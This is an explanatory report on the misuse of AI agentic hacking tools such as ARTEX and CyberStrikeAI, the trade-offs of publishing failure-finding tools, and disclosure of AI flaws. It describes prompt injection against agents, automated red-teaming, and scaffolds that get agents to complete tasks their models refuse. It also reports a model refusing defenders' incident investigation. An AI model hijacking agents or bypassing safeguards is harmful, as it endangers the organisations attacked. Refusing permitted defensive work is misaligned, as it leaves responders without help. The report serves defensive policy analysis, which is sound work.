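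Some failures are closer to working attacks than others. When run, 75 of the scripts exceeded their time or memory limits. The better model correctly predicted how these scripts would end only 49% of the time, and the other model almost never did. If an agent trusted a wrong prediction and ran such a script without limits, the script could tie up the computer, so an attacker would need little beyond the test script itself. The researchers recommend limits on running time and memory, which would contain the damage even when the prediction was wrong.

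The argument that no public agent uses world models is stronger, but it may not hold for long. Publishing early gives designers time to add limits before anyone depends on these systems. But the researchers consider several of the weaknesses fundamental. For example, no program can predict how long every other program will run. A description of those weaknesses will still be useful to attackers when such agents appear.

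The sign study gives some idea of how much protection an incomplete description offers. None of the three teams whose methods Wang and colleagues tested had released their code, so the researchers rebuilt the attacks from the papers, with help from the original teams that a criminal would be unlikely to get. Two of the rebuilt attacks succeeded about as often as the originals (60.5% against 63.5%, and 98.7% against 98.8%), and the third did better than the original. Withholding the code therefore didn't stop specialists, but most of the attacks failed on real cars because those cars differ from the research models.

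Leaving out the complete attack limits the risk most when the missing part is hard to produce, as it usually is with moving vehicles. It protects less when the missing part is text, because a language model can draft a version, test it on a copy of the agent and try again. GPT-Red did this with the vending machine, starting from a description of the system and a good simulation.

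## Have automated testing tools been used in real attacks?

Yes, on a large scale, but the known targets are computer networks. In 2026, criminals and state-backed hackers began using a new kind of penetration-testing tool, in which AI agents do much of the work of breaking into a network. Their makers sell or publish these tools so that owners can test their own networks. Because the tools attack networks rather than vehicles or robots, they are evidence about failure searches only by analogy.

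The analogy is useful because the developers of these tools, like Guo and colleagues with CADET, published software meant for defenders where anyone could download it. Two of these developers later tried to withdraw their software, so their cases also show how far a developer can reverse a release.

### ARTEX

In July 2026, a developer who writes in Chinese under the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, an AI agent, on the code-sharing site GitHub. It was open source, so anyone could run, copy or change it. Its stated aim was to help organisations test their own security, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese developer makes Artex AI agent closed-source after South Korean bank hack* (2026).

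Attackers were using ARTEX by August, according to an FBI notice of 13 November that gHale (2026) summarises in *ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework Advisory*. Attacks on South Korean banks began in late September, and at least nine banks either disclosed that they were targets or were named as targets in local news reports. On 7 October, the security company CrowdStrike said the suspect was most likely a 26-year-old in China who had used ARTEX and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. According to the FBI, the attackers took the personal data of about 67,000 people.

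The biggest known operation involved ConnectWise, a company that makes software for managing other firms' computers. TechSpot's *FBI says hackers are using an autonomous AI tool* (2026) reports that the attackers went through ConnectWise to reach the Microsoft 365 accounts of at least 2,250 of its customers.

Autumn-27 withdrew the code on 8 October, the day after CrowdStrike's statement. The developer said ARTEX would become closed source, with no further public versions and no maintenance, and disclaimed responsibility for illegal use. In *‘The Code Is Already Copied Everywhere’*, Cox (2026) quotes Autumn-27 as calling the attacks "entirely counter to my original intent".

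By then other people had the code. An English translation appeared on GitHub the same day, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026), and by 24 November GitHub users had copied it more than 6,900 times. In late November, several people Cox spoke to were still offering the tool to anyone. The FBI notice also mentions a paid edition, ARTEX PRO. The Hacker News lists a version of that name among the renamed copies, so it isn't clear that Autumn-27 is the seller.

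### Counting the copies

People control ARTEX through a web console, and many leave it visible from the internet, so security companies can count some copies. On 5 November, Check Point's *Inside ARTEX* (2026) reported 2,557 systems that had hosted the tool, 1,608 of them live. Lake's *ARTEX* (2026), published the same day by the internet-scanning company Censys, reported 1,465. The FBI thought the true number of installations was probably much higher, since these counts leave out any copy behind a firewall.

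The longest record comes from the security company Intezer, which found 8,427 exposed consoles between 1 June and 24 November. Of these, 7,596 (90%) first appeared after the withdrawal. The number of new consoles rose from fewer than ten a week in August to between 900 and 1,300 a week.

These totals overstate the number of users. Intezer counted internet addresses, so a console that moved to a new server was counted twice. Half the consoles were reachable for eight days or less. About 4,200 consoles were online in the last week of the data, more than twice Check Point's figure for early November, although a total for a whole week will always be higher than a count at one moment.

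ARTEX kept spreading after the withdrawal, which The Hacker News describes as the opposite of what the withdrawal was supposed to achieve. However, the figures don't show that the withdrawal made things worse. There had already been 831 consoles by 8 October. Fewer than ten a week were appearing in August, so most of the 831 probably appeared in September and early October, which means the tool was spreading quickly before Autumn-27 acted. The withdrawal also came during heavy news coverage of the bank attacks, which may have drawn far more attention to ARTEX than the withdrawal did.

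An earlier withdrawal might have worked if it had come within days, but Autumn-27 would have had to act before there was any public evidence of misuse. ARTEX gathered an estimated 1,500 to 2,000 stars (GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks) in its first ten weeks, and one person with a saved copy is enough to put the code back online.

### CyberStrikeAI

In the second case, ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, bought CyberStrikeAI, another open-source penetration-testing tool, in late September 2026. On 26 November it discontinued the open-source version and removed it from GitHub. ThreatBook said it did this because attackers worldwide were increasingly using such tools, including CyberStrikeAI.

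GitHub users had made more than 1,300 copies of CyberStrikeAI before ThreatBook ended its open-source version, and some independent copies are still available, according to The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026). ThreatBook could only advise people to question whether copies found elsewhere were safe and reliable. It still offers a closed edition to companies it has verified. Developers can also set this kind of restriction before release.

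CyberStrikeAI's GitHub page told people to use the tool only on systems they owned or had explicit permission to test. Autumn-27 also described ARTEX as a tool for authorised testing. Neither statement prevented misuse. The security company Kaspersky described a campaign in which attackers used CyberStrikeAI against educational organisations in several African and Latin American countries. Such a warning may remind an honest tester to get permission, but it won't stop someone who intends to misuse the tool.

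Misuse of testing tools predates AI agents. Cobalt Strike, which dates from 2012, simulates how hackers break into a network. Unlike ARTEX, it requires a licence, but attackers, including state-sponsored groups, have widely used pirated copies (Martin, 2026, *Fortra revokes all Cobalt Strike licenses after ‘AI-driven’ security incident*).

### Speed and scale without new techniques

On 30 November, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued an alert about ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and three similar tools. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (CISA, 2026) reports that the agency has responded to numerous incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure. A spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies were affected (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal,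 state agencies*).

CISA's main finding is that the tools let attackers work faster, reach more organisations and try a wider variety of routes into each one, using the same techniques against the same vulnerabilities as before.

A tool that adds no new techniques can still give an attacker substantial uplift, which is what the tool lets them do beyond what they could do without it. Suppose an attacker working by hand can try ten organisations a month, with a 5% chance of getting into each. That attacker can expect one break-in every two months. With a tool that makes it possible to try 200 organisations a month at the same odds, the attacker can expect ten break-ins a month, 20 times as many, using the same techniques.

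A tool can also increase the number of attackers. The FBI warned that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex operations against several targets at once. If the tool in the example also doubled the number of people able to attack, there would be 40 times as many victims.

The speed of the attacks is a separate problem, because many organisations rely on staff to notice and stop intrusions. In some ARTEX intrusions, the attacker gained privileged access less than three hours after choosing a target. The attacks generate plenty of alerts, but according to TechSpot, an alert may reach staff when the attacker is already spreading through the network.

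A forgotten weakness also becomes more dangerous when searching takes little effort. Barracuda, a security company, lost control of some of its credentials because it had never cancelled a login for an outside service it no longer used. A person with limited time might never have checked that login. In its notice, the FBI describes ARTEX as particularly good at finding and exploiting such neglected weaknesses. This is the closest parallel to an automated search for vehicle failures, which also tries conditions that a human tester would skip.

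CISA's finding is partly good news for defenders, because familiar weaknesses have known remedies. Most of the agency's advice is standard, such as installing security updates promptly and requiring more than a password to log in. TechSpot attributes the South Korean breaches largely to weak security, including the lack of a second login step. By contrast, a developer whose AI agent is vulnerable to an unfamiliar prompt injection may have no ready-made remedy and may have to retrain the agent.

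The finding may also have an exception. Greig reports that Amazon has linked Chinese hackers to a possible "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about, allegedly discovered with Cairn while they were breaking into universities in Asia. Cairn is another of the tools in CISA's alert. If Amazon is right, at least one of these tools has helped attackers find a new weakness as well as exploit old ones faster. One case wouldn't overturn CISA's general conclusion, which rests on many incidents, but the agency published no figures showing how often such exceptions occur.

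The network cases are a fairly good guide to attacks on AI agents, but they probably overstate the uplift for attacks on vehicles. Most of the uplift from ARTEX comes from attacking many targets at a distance. Someone trying to hijack AI agents can do this too, by sending the same text in thousands of emails. Someone attacking vehicles still has to arrange the conditions around each car.

The failure of withdrawal carries over more directly. Copying a driving simulator's search code is no harder than copying ARTEX.

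### Who was using the tools?

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the use was defensive. Many of the consoles in Intezer's count belong to researchers and red teams. *Сотні хакерських ШІ інструментів Artex стали публічно доступними в інтернеті* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site, reports that Silas Cutler, the Censys researcher who wrote up its findings, also said authorised testers run many of the copies. Cutler found it hard to explain why hundreds of copies were open to the internet, because ARTEX doesn't need to be exposed that way.

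TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* reports that at least a tenth of the exposed copies, or about 150 of the 1,465 counted, were in use alongside other malicious tools. Some of this use may be legitimate, since authorised testers often use attack tools too, so the figure is not a reliable minimum for criminal use. The other copies could belong to defenders, to attackers who kept their other tools elsewhere, or to people who installed ARTEX out of curiosity and never used it.

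Exposed consoles are also an unrepresentative sample, because careful professionals, whether attackers or defenders, would hide theirs. The share of attackers among people who hide their consoles could be higher or lower.

Successful defensive use is reported even less often. A bank attacked with ARTEX may have to tell regulators and customers, and the FBI may issue a notice, but bank staff who use ARTEX to find and cancel an old login have no reason to tell anyone. Public reports will therefore describe far more harm than benefit, whatever the true balance. They are good evidence that misuse happened, but poor evidence on whether publishing such tools does more harm than good.

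### What would attackers have done without them?

Measuring how much ARTEX helped attackers would require comparing them with attackers who didn't have it, and no such comparison exists. CISA's alert lists five tools of this kind, so someone who couldn't get one could have tried another. The suspect in the bank attacks also used Claude Code, a general programming agent, and might have done some of the work with that alone.

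Part of the apparent uplift from ARTEX also comes from other companies' language models, which it connects to instead of containing its own. As those models improve, attackers who write their own software around them will improve too, with or without Autumn-27's code. But somebody with little skill could not have written ARTEX, so a free, finished tool may have enabled the least capable attackers to carry out attacks they otherwise would not have.

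The rise in attacks fits either account. Greig reports that firms that help organisations recover from break-ins told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. ARTEX spread during that period, but several similar tools were also available, and the underlying models had had a year to improve. A stronger test would compare attackers of similar skill before and after they adopted the tool, or compare the number of attacks in the months after a release with the number expected from the earlier trend. Investigators who recover attackers' records might be able to make the first comparison, at least roughly.

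### Vehicles, robots and AI agents

The CISA alert is about network break-ins and doesn't describe anyone using a failure search to crash a vehicle, make a robot do harm or hijack an AI agent. Given the alert's subject, the lack of such cases is weak evidence that nobody has done so. The attacks on cars, robot arms and OpenAI's vending machine described earlier were all tests by researchers, so they don't show whether any criminal has used a failure search to develop an attack.

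Such a case could be hard to recognise. CrowdStrike connected the bank attacks to ARTEX partly because the attacker had left a directory open on the tool's server, and the companies counting copies rely on similar carelessness. Someone could search for driving failures in a simulator on a private computer, without contacting the car's manufacturer or leaving anything on the car. If they then caused a crash with a lawful-looking manoeuvre like those ACERO finds, the police would probably record an ordinary accident.

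An attack on an AI agent should leave more evidence, because the injected text may survive in an inbox or in the agent's logs. But investigators couldn't tell from the text alone whether a person or a program wrote it. They would need the attacker's files or a close match with the output of a known tool. Developers who keep records of real prompt injections could look for such matches, which would at least show whether attackers are using published search tools against agents.

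## Does publishing a failure-finding tool help attackers or defenders more?

Attackers have used published testing tools on a large scale, but the record of ARTEX doesn't show whether publishing it did more harm than good. A tool that helps attackers may still be worth publishing if it helps defenders more, or if attackers would soon have obtained a similar tool anyway.

### The case for release

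The usual argument for publishing is that attackers will have good tools whatever researchers do. Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi (2026) make this argument in *AVISE* for their open-source framework, which runs automated security tests on AI systems. They accept that attackers could use it against deployed systems, but argue that if researchers stopped publishing such tools, security would stagnate, "leaving only malicious actors with sophisticated tools".

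Keeping these tools secret also hurts defenders more than attackers. A criminal group needs only one good tool, which it can write, steal or buy. The defenders include every company that runs an AI agent or a fleet of robots, and most of them could never build such a tool themselves. Publishing one also lets buyers and regulators test a system themselves instead of trusting a developer's report that its own search found nothing.

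Restrictions can hurt defenders when they are responding to an attack. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to investigate with one of Anthropic's models, but its cybersecurity safeguards made it refuse, according to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026). The staff switched to an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

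Tests by Lempinen and colleagues give some idea of what a release adds. They tried 25 scripted conversations from an earlier published attack on each of nine open-weight models. By their own reading of the transcripts, the scripts drew out harmful instructions in 19 of 225 conversations. When a small language model adapted the later messages to the target's replies, the number rose to 108. Someone who downloads the framework therefore gets a much more effective attack than the earlier paper offered. But the small model is also free to download, so a competent attacker could probably have made the same improvement alone.

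The argument for publishing these tools is weak where it assumes that defenders will otherwise have no good ones. OpenAI kept GPT-Red private and still used it to make its own models more robust. Secrecy most harms defenders who can't build a tool and wouldn't be given one, such as small companies and independent researchers.

### The case for restriction

Happe and colleagues study AI agents that break into computer networks. They argue that older attack tools were always predictable in at least one respect, and that AI agents are unpredictable in three at once:

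- **Actions.** An agent may choose differently each time it runs, and nobody can fully explain its choices beforehand or afterwards.
- **Impact.** An agent pursues a general goal against whatever target it meets, so the damage has no obvious limit.
- **Users.** People with little training can run an agent, so nobody knows how many will, or how skilled they will be.

Earlier security tools each removed one limit on misuse, but the limits that remained made up for it. Nobody can predict which bugs a fuzzer will find, but running one used to take expertise, and its output is a list of bugs that does nothing by itself. Metasploit, a popular penetration-testing tool, gave many more people access to working attacks, but it contained a fixed set of them and a person chose the targets.

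Developers also lose control over how capable a published agent becomes, because users can connect it to a newer language model. The success rate of Cochise, a research prototype that Happe and Cito built, rose by a factor of 16 to 25 with newer models. A tool that its developer rightly judged too weak to be dangerous at release may be dangerous a year later, and by then it is too late to withdraw it, as ARTEX's developer discovered.

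Happe and colleagues conclude that the short-term effect favours attackers, although cheap testing may eventually help organisations that can't afford it now. They favour open-weight models in general because defenders can use and inspect them, but would control access to models with offensive abilities.

Their argument fits some failure searches better than others. A search for driving failures resembles their fuzzer, because it produces a list of conditions that an attacker would still have to create on a road. GPT-Red is closer to the agents they worry about, because it writes the attack itself, adapts it to the target and can repeat this against many different systems.

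### When does published knowledge favour defence?

Shevlane and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2019), offer a general way to compare the two effects. Publication helps attackers only if they can use the knowledge and wouldn't have obtained it anyway. Releasing a tool should therefore give the most help to attackers who are skilled enough to run it but not to build one. The benefit to defenders depends on whether publication leads more people to look for a remedy, whether a good remedy exists, and how easily that remedy can be spread.

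Publishing a software flaw often helps defenders more than attackers, because the developer can usually write a patch and send it to users, and publicity gives both a reason to act quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against assuming that AI research works the same way, partly because some weaknesses AI exposes are much harder to patch.

The hard-to-patch weaknesses they had in mind are social practices that people could exploit with AI. For example, many people trust a familiar voice on the telephone, and no update will quickly change that habit if software can imitate the voice. This reasoning doesn't cover a flaw inside a driving planner or an AI agent, which the developer can at least try to repair. We need other evidence to tell whether those repairs work.

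### A model with 100 flaws

A small model shows how the same release can help either side. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, all equally serious. Attackers find A of them, and defenders have fixed a share c of the ones attackers find. The number that attackers can still use is

A × (1 − c)

Before the release, attackers find 5 flaws and defenders fix 20 at random. On average, those 20 include one of the attackers' 5, so 4 remain usable. After the release, attackers find 50 and defenders find 80.

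| Situation | Flaws attackers find | Share of those that defenders fix | Usable flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | 5 | 20% | 4 |
| After release: independent finds, all 80 fixed | 50 | 80% | 10 |
| After release: same flaws, all 80 fixed before attackers use them | 50 | 100% | 0 |
| After release: same flaws, half of the 80 fixed | 50 | 50% | 25 |

Defenders find four times as many flaws as before in every version of the release, but the number of flaws attackers can use ranges from 0 to 25. If defenders fix only half of the flaws they find and the two sides search independently, that number rises to 30.

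The release makes the system safer only if fewer than four flaws remain usable. If attackers find 50 flaws, defenders must fix more than 92% of them. If the tool only doubled the number attackers find, from 5 to 10, defenders would have to fix more than 60%. A tool that helps attackers find many more flaws therefore requires defenders to fix a very large share of them, even if it helps defenders too.

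All of this assumes that attackers would have stayed at five flaws if the tool had not been published. If they instead write an equally good tool and find 50 flaws, while defenders without the tool still fix only 20, attackers can use 40. Publishing the tool would cut that to 10, or to 25 if defenders could fix only half of what they found. Publishing therefore looks sensible if attackers already have an equivalent tool and reckless if they don't, and much of the disagreement between Lempinen and colleagues and Happe and colleagues stems from different assumptions about whether they do.

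The model also leaves out the number of attackers. CISA found that the new network tools mainly make familiar attacks faster and more widespread. If a release cut the number of usable flaws from four to two but raised the number of attackers from 10 to 100, there would probably be many more victims.

### Do attackers and defenders find the same flaws?

Most research on how often different people find the same flaw concerns ordinary software, where governments want to know whether a flaw they keep secret will stay secret. In 2017, the RAND Corporation, a US think tank, examined a collection of flaws unknown to the software's makers. CyberScoop reports that other people had discovered about 5.7% of them after one year and 40% after 14 years. Over 90 days the figure was below 1%. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection was small and perhaps unusual. RAND measured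 how often flaws became public, which may differ from how often a rival found them in secret.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) got higher figures from more than 2,600 flaws reported to software makers. Of these flaws, 12.7% had each been reported by at least two separate parties. The rate was 10.8% for the Chrome browser and 21.9% for Android phones. The data include only flaws that somebody chose to report, so they don't show how often criminals had found them too.

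The low rates of overlap in both studies may only mean that one side had found few flaws, so they don't establish that defenders will miss most of what attackers find. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and defenders have found 10% of the flaws that attackers know about. If defenders have found ten flaws in total, chance alone would produce that rate. If they have found only two, chance would produce a rate of 2%, so the two sides are strongly drawn to the same flaws. Neither study can distinguish these cases, because nobody knew how many flaws the software contained.

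The studies also mostly describe people searching in their own ways. Publishing a tool should increase the overlap, since two people who run the same program on the same system will tend to look in the same places. In *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) explain that the first version of the Harvard study mistakenly counted many duplicate reports from Google's own automated bug-finder as rediscoveries. They were right to remove these, because one party finding a bug twice isn't rediscovery. But the duplicates do show an automated search returning to the same flaws, much as the truck search kept causing the same kind of crash.

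An attacker doesn't have to run the tool the way its developer intended, though. A carmaker that relied on the safety-testing tool AV-Fuzzer would have missed three-quarters of the kinds of harmful manoeuvre found by ACERO, a tool that searches for attacks. To find the same failures as an attacker, defenders have to run the attacker's version of the search as well as their own.

As more attackers and defenders search with language models, they may also find many of the same flaws. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites evidence that different models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. However, a developer who uses similar models to write and test software may miss the same flaw both times, leaving it for an attacker with a different method. Ghanem treats this risk as a hypothesis because nobody has yet measured it across building, defending and testing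 together.

### How many failures can defenders fix?

Finding a flaw protects nobody until somebody repairs it, and automated repair still lags behind automated search. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, programs working without human help found 54 of 63 planted flaws. They also found 18 previously unknown flaws in real open-source software and, according to Ghanem, patched 11 of them. If defenders in the 100-flaw model repaired the same share of the flaws they found, and both sides found the same flaws, attackers could still use about 19, which is fewer than 25 but many more than the four before release.

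Defenders are also limited by how quickly people can fix the flaws a tool finds. In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and its partners use an AI model to look for flaws in important software. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Vulnerability Finding* charts an early update on the project, from 23,019 finds to 88 public advisories. Many finds may have been false alarms or duplicates, so 88 out of 23,019 isn't a repair rate, but the chart also shows 1,006 flaws that had not yet been patched.

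Small teams have the most trouble handling the volume of bug reports. The maintainers of cURL, a networking program that billions of devices use, received so many worthless AI-written reports that the share of valid ones fell from about 15% to 5% in 2025. They stopped paying for reports in early 2026. Happe and colleagues note that the reports have since become much better, but the maintainers now spend hours every day on the good ones. Another search tool would mostly add to such a team's backlog.

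Learned systems are harder to repair than ordinary software. A programmer can often remove a software flaw completely by adding a missing check, but retraining a model usually makes a failure less likely without ruling it out. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, reports no known case of a machine-learning system for a non-trivial task withstanding a well-resourced attack. It adds that language models remained exploitable even after substantial training against attacks, whereas ordinary software had become noticeably more secure.

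Highly skilled systems can also be exploited. FAR.AI researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. They used less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet their opponent won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. The same strategy also beat other Go programs. The result is striking because Go programs are built to withstand opponents.

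OpenAI's work with GPT-Red shows that training can turn an attack that nearly always works into one that rarely does. That would count as a fix in the 100-flaw model, but an attacker who can send thousands of messages could still use the attack. Robustness to one kind of attack also may not carry over to others. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers and found no single defence for AI agents that does well on robustness, coverage, cost and scale together.

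Fixes can be easier to distribute for learned systems than for much ordinary software. A company that hosts its model centrally can replace the weak version for everybody at once, as OpenAI did with its browser agent. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a fix that spreads this easily strengthens the case for publication. This doesn't apply to open-weight models, because the developer can't update copies that other people have downloaded.

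### Who moves first?

The count of usable flaws covers only one moment, but attackers can do a lot of damage while defenders are still fixing them. One way to include time is to multiply the number of usable flaws by the days they stay usable.

Without a release, four usable flaws produce 1,460 flaw-days in a year. If a release immediately gives attackers 50 flaws and defenders fix every one after 60 days, the total is 3,000 flaw-days, about twice as many. No usable flaws remain after that, but it still takes about two years for the benefit to outweigh the early harm. To break even within one year, defenders would have to fix all 50 flaws in about 29 days.

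Happe and colleagues can therefore be right that attackers gain in the short term even if defenders gain in the long term. For the same reason, even a short delay matters. More than 60% of the rediscoveries that Herr and colleagues counted for Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, so a patch that takes a month to write may come too late for most rediscoveries. The pattern may partly reflect quick repairs, since people are less likely to report a flaw that the developer has already fixed.

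Attackers are often faster than defenders. Shahriar and colleagues found that AI agents built for attack usually act more independently than those built for defence, which often wait for a person's approval. Defenders have good reason to be careful, because a bad repair can break a working system. A developer who retrained a self-driving car to brake for pale lorries would also want to check that it hadn't started braking for shadows, while an attacker doesn't need to make such checks.

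Defenders who get the tool first can fix flaws before attackers use it to find them. Anthropic limited public access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is good at finding software flaws, but Mozilla could use it on the Firefox browser. Happe and colleagues report that Mozilla identified 423 security fixes in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. The April total included 271 fixes credited to the model in a single Firefox release. Mozilla could make those repairs before most attackers could run the same model on its code.

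The Firefox case is good evidence for giving defenders a head start, but because most attackers didn't have the model, it is only weak evidence for publishing immediately. Mozilla also has a professional security team and a browser that can update itself. cURL's maintainers would need a much longer head start to get the same result.

### What could attackers use instead?

Withholding a tool protects defenders only while attackers lack a good substitute. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) provides some evidence on whether they have one for network attacks. All three work for Scale AI, which sells this kind of testing to AI developers and has a commercial interest in the results. In September 2026, Scale tested six models with 1,849 prompts asking for help with cyber misuse. The most compliant one, an open-weight model, gave a specific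 and usable answer to 44% of them. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two below 1%.

Oathout and colleagues conclude that when a closed model refuses a harmless security question, the honest user loses help and the attacker goes elsewhere. Their figures support the claim that attackers have alternatives, but don't show that the answers would have worked, because another language model graded them and the published test used single messages rather than complete attacks. The prompts also didn't cover how to hijack an AI agent or make a car crash.

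Releasing a tool like ARTEX can help attackers even when they already have a model that will answer their questions. The release gives them the scaffold, which is the software that provides a model with its tools, memory and plan of work. Shahriar and colleagues found that much of the offensive power of AI agents comes from the scaffold. Some of these agents complete tasks that the underlying model refuses when asked directly.

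Some failure searches are much harder to replicate than others. The code for adaptive stress testing has been public for years, and textbooks explain the method. A carmaker that publishes another search of this kind gives attackers little they couldn't already get, while smaller developers may gain a tool adapted to driving. The accurate simulator published with it could be more useful to an attacker than the search itself.

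GPT-Red is at the other extreme, because very few attackers could afford the computing power that OpenAI used to train it. Publishing it could take many attackers from finding roughly five failures to finding roughly 50, and there is no evidence in the record of repaired models that developers would reliably fix 92% of those. OpenAI's decision to keep it private therefore looks sound for now. The advantage of keeping it private will shrink as searches that need no special training, such as Kang and colleagues' design, improve.

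## Who is told about a failure, and how much is published?

A developer can keep a search tool private and still publish the failures it finds. Someone has to decide who is told about each failure, when, and in how much detail. People who find ordinary software flaws usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which they first tell those who can fix the flaw and publish later, on an agreed schedule.

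### How coordinated disclosure works

The procedure has four steps:

1. **Private report.** The finder tells the software's maker how to reproduce the flaw, and tells nobody else.
2. **Confirmation.** The maker reproduces the flaw, works out which versions have it, and agrees a publication date with the finder.
3. **Fix.** The maker writes a patch and sends it to users.
4. **Publication.** The finder or the maker describes the flaw, so that everyone who uses the software can check whether they need the patch. If the deadline passes without a patch, the finder may publish anyway.

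Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, is known for giving makers 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, which passes reports from finders to makers, has traditionally allowed 45 days. A deadline gives makers a reason to fix flaws quickly. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu et al., 2026) cites research showing that disclosure by outsiders greatly sped up companies' patches. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act now requires software manufacturers to have a disclosure process.

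Handling some flaws takes more than two parties. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes a five-stage plan from OpenAI for fixing flaws that AI finds in other people's software. The plan draws on work with the programming language PHP and lets the software's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first.

### Where the procedure strains

Coordinated disclosure works best when one maker can write a patch that removes the flaw. Failures in autonomous systems often don't fit that description.

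One failure may affect systems from many companies. If a piece of injected text hijacks AI agents from eight companies, whoever finds it has to tell all eight and wait for the slowest. Suppose each company has a 90% chance of finishing its fix within 90 days. The chance that all eight finish in time is about 43%. If each company also has a 5% chance of leaking the failure, the chance that at least one does is about 34%. Telling only the biggest companies would reduce the risk of a leak but leave the others' users exposed.

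Retraining may only make a failure rarer, so it is hard to tell when the maker has fixed it. One class of attack, for example, still worked about 4% of the time on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. An engineer who tried such an attack ten times would have about a two-thirds chance of seeing no successes, and might declare it fixed. It would take 74 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. A maker who tries to reproduce a rare failure only twice may also wrongly dismiss the report. Longpre and colleagues add that many AI products run on the company's own servers without a visible version number, so outsiders can't easily tell which version they tested.

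The developer of an open-weight model can't update downloaded copies, so publishing a flaw in the model never becomes safe the way publishing a software flaw does once most users have installed a patch.

Finally, many reporting channels accept only security flaws, and the unsafe behaviour may not count as one. A car that doesn't brake for a pale lorry under a low sun is dangerous even if nobody has hacked it. Google's reward programme defines four kinds of prompt attack and accepts reports of three, while reports of harmful content go elsewhere.

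### Proposals for reporting AI flaws

Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, from AI developers, security organisations and public databases. Three let people report anonymously, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Many AI researchers didn't know the developers' channels existed.

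They found little evidence that AI developers pass reports to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Someone who reports a flaw to one company may therefore leave the others vulnerable without realising it.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by several of the same researchers, had proposed three remedies: standard flaw reports with rules of conduct for testers, disclosure programmes that accept many kinds of flaws and protect testers legally, and a shared system for passing reports to everyone concerned. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) describes how such a system could work. Organisations would subscribe to labels, so that Meta, for example, would receive every report labelled with one of its Llama models.

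FLARE-AI, an open-source form, is an attempt to build this. It starts with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory. The reporter can download the finished report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and databases at once. The form also covers hazards that involve no attacker, so it could be used to report the lorry failure.

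The design handles duplicated paperwork well, but Longpre and colleagues haven't yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes. Sending one report to many recipients also increases the risk of a leak. The form doesn't store reports centrally, which removes one target for attackers, but each recipient still has a copy. The 32 organisations that advised on the design included no carmaker or vehicle regulator, so the design is better suited to language models than to vehicles.

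### Legal protection for testers

Testers who report a flaw in good faith have some legal protection, but less when the flaw doesn't involve security. In 2022 the US Justice Department told its prosecutors not to bring federal hacking charges over good-faith security research. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. It covers only security research, which may not include testing whether a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice.

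Copyright law has a similar gap. US law restricts bypassing technical locks on software but exempts security research. In 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended against a further exemption for research into bias and other harmful output from AI. It reasoned that researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms. A company can still close a tester's account for breaking its terms of use.

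Companies can fill part of the gap with a safe harbour, a promise not to take action against testers who follow agreed rules. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* recommends extending these promises to people who test AI. Each promise covers only the company that makes it, so someone testing a flaw shared by agents from eight companies would need a promise from each company.

A company's promise can't protect testers from every criminal law. Possessing child sexual abuse material may be illegal even if a tester keeps it only as evidence that an image generator produced it. FLARE-AI therefore doesn't accept reports of this material and directs people to the appropriate authorities instead.

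*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes a different safe harbour, for the companies themselves. A company that found a violation through systematic auditing, disclosed it promptly and corrected it could receive a lower penalty or none. This addresses the problem that a developer who expects punishment for whatever a failure search finds has a reason not to search. The proposal excludes certain serious or bad-faith cases, and it would need that exclusion to stop companies from using disclosure as an easy way to avoid penalties.

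### How vehicle makers report faults

Vehicle law is older and more public. In the US, a manufacturer must tell NHTSA within five working days of determining that a vehicle has a safety defect. It must then notify owners and repair the defect for free. This counts as a recall even if the repair is a software update that the car downloads. Drivers and researchers can also complain to NHTSA, which may open an investigation.

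NHTSA often publishes its suspicions before it reaches a conclusion. For example, the public could read about Tesla's crashes in glare, fog and dust while the investigation was still open. Under the usual procedure for disclosing software flaws, drivers might have heard nothing until Tesla had a fix. The early warning was useful to drivers, who can protect themselves by not relying on the system in poor visibility, and it gives an attacker little help.

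The duty to report depends on the manufacturer deciding that its car has a defect. A failure search makes that decision harder, because a collision that has happened only in a simulator, under rare conditions, may or may not indicate a defect in the car.

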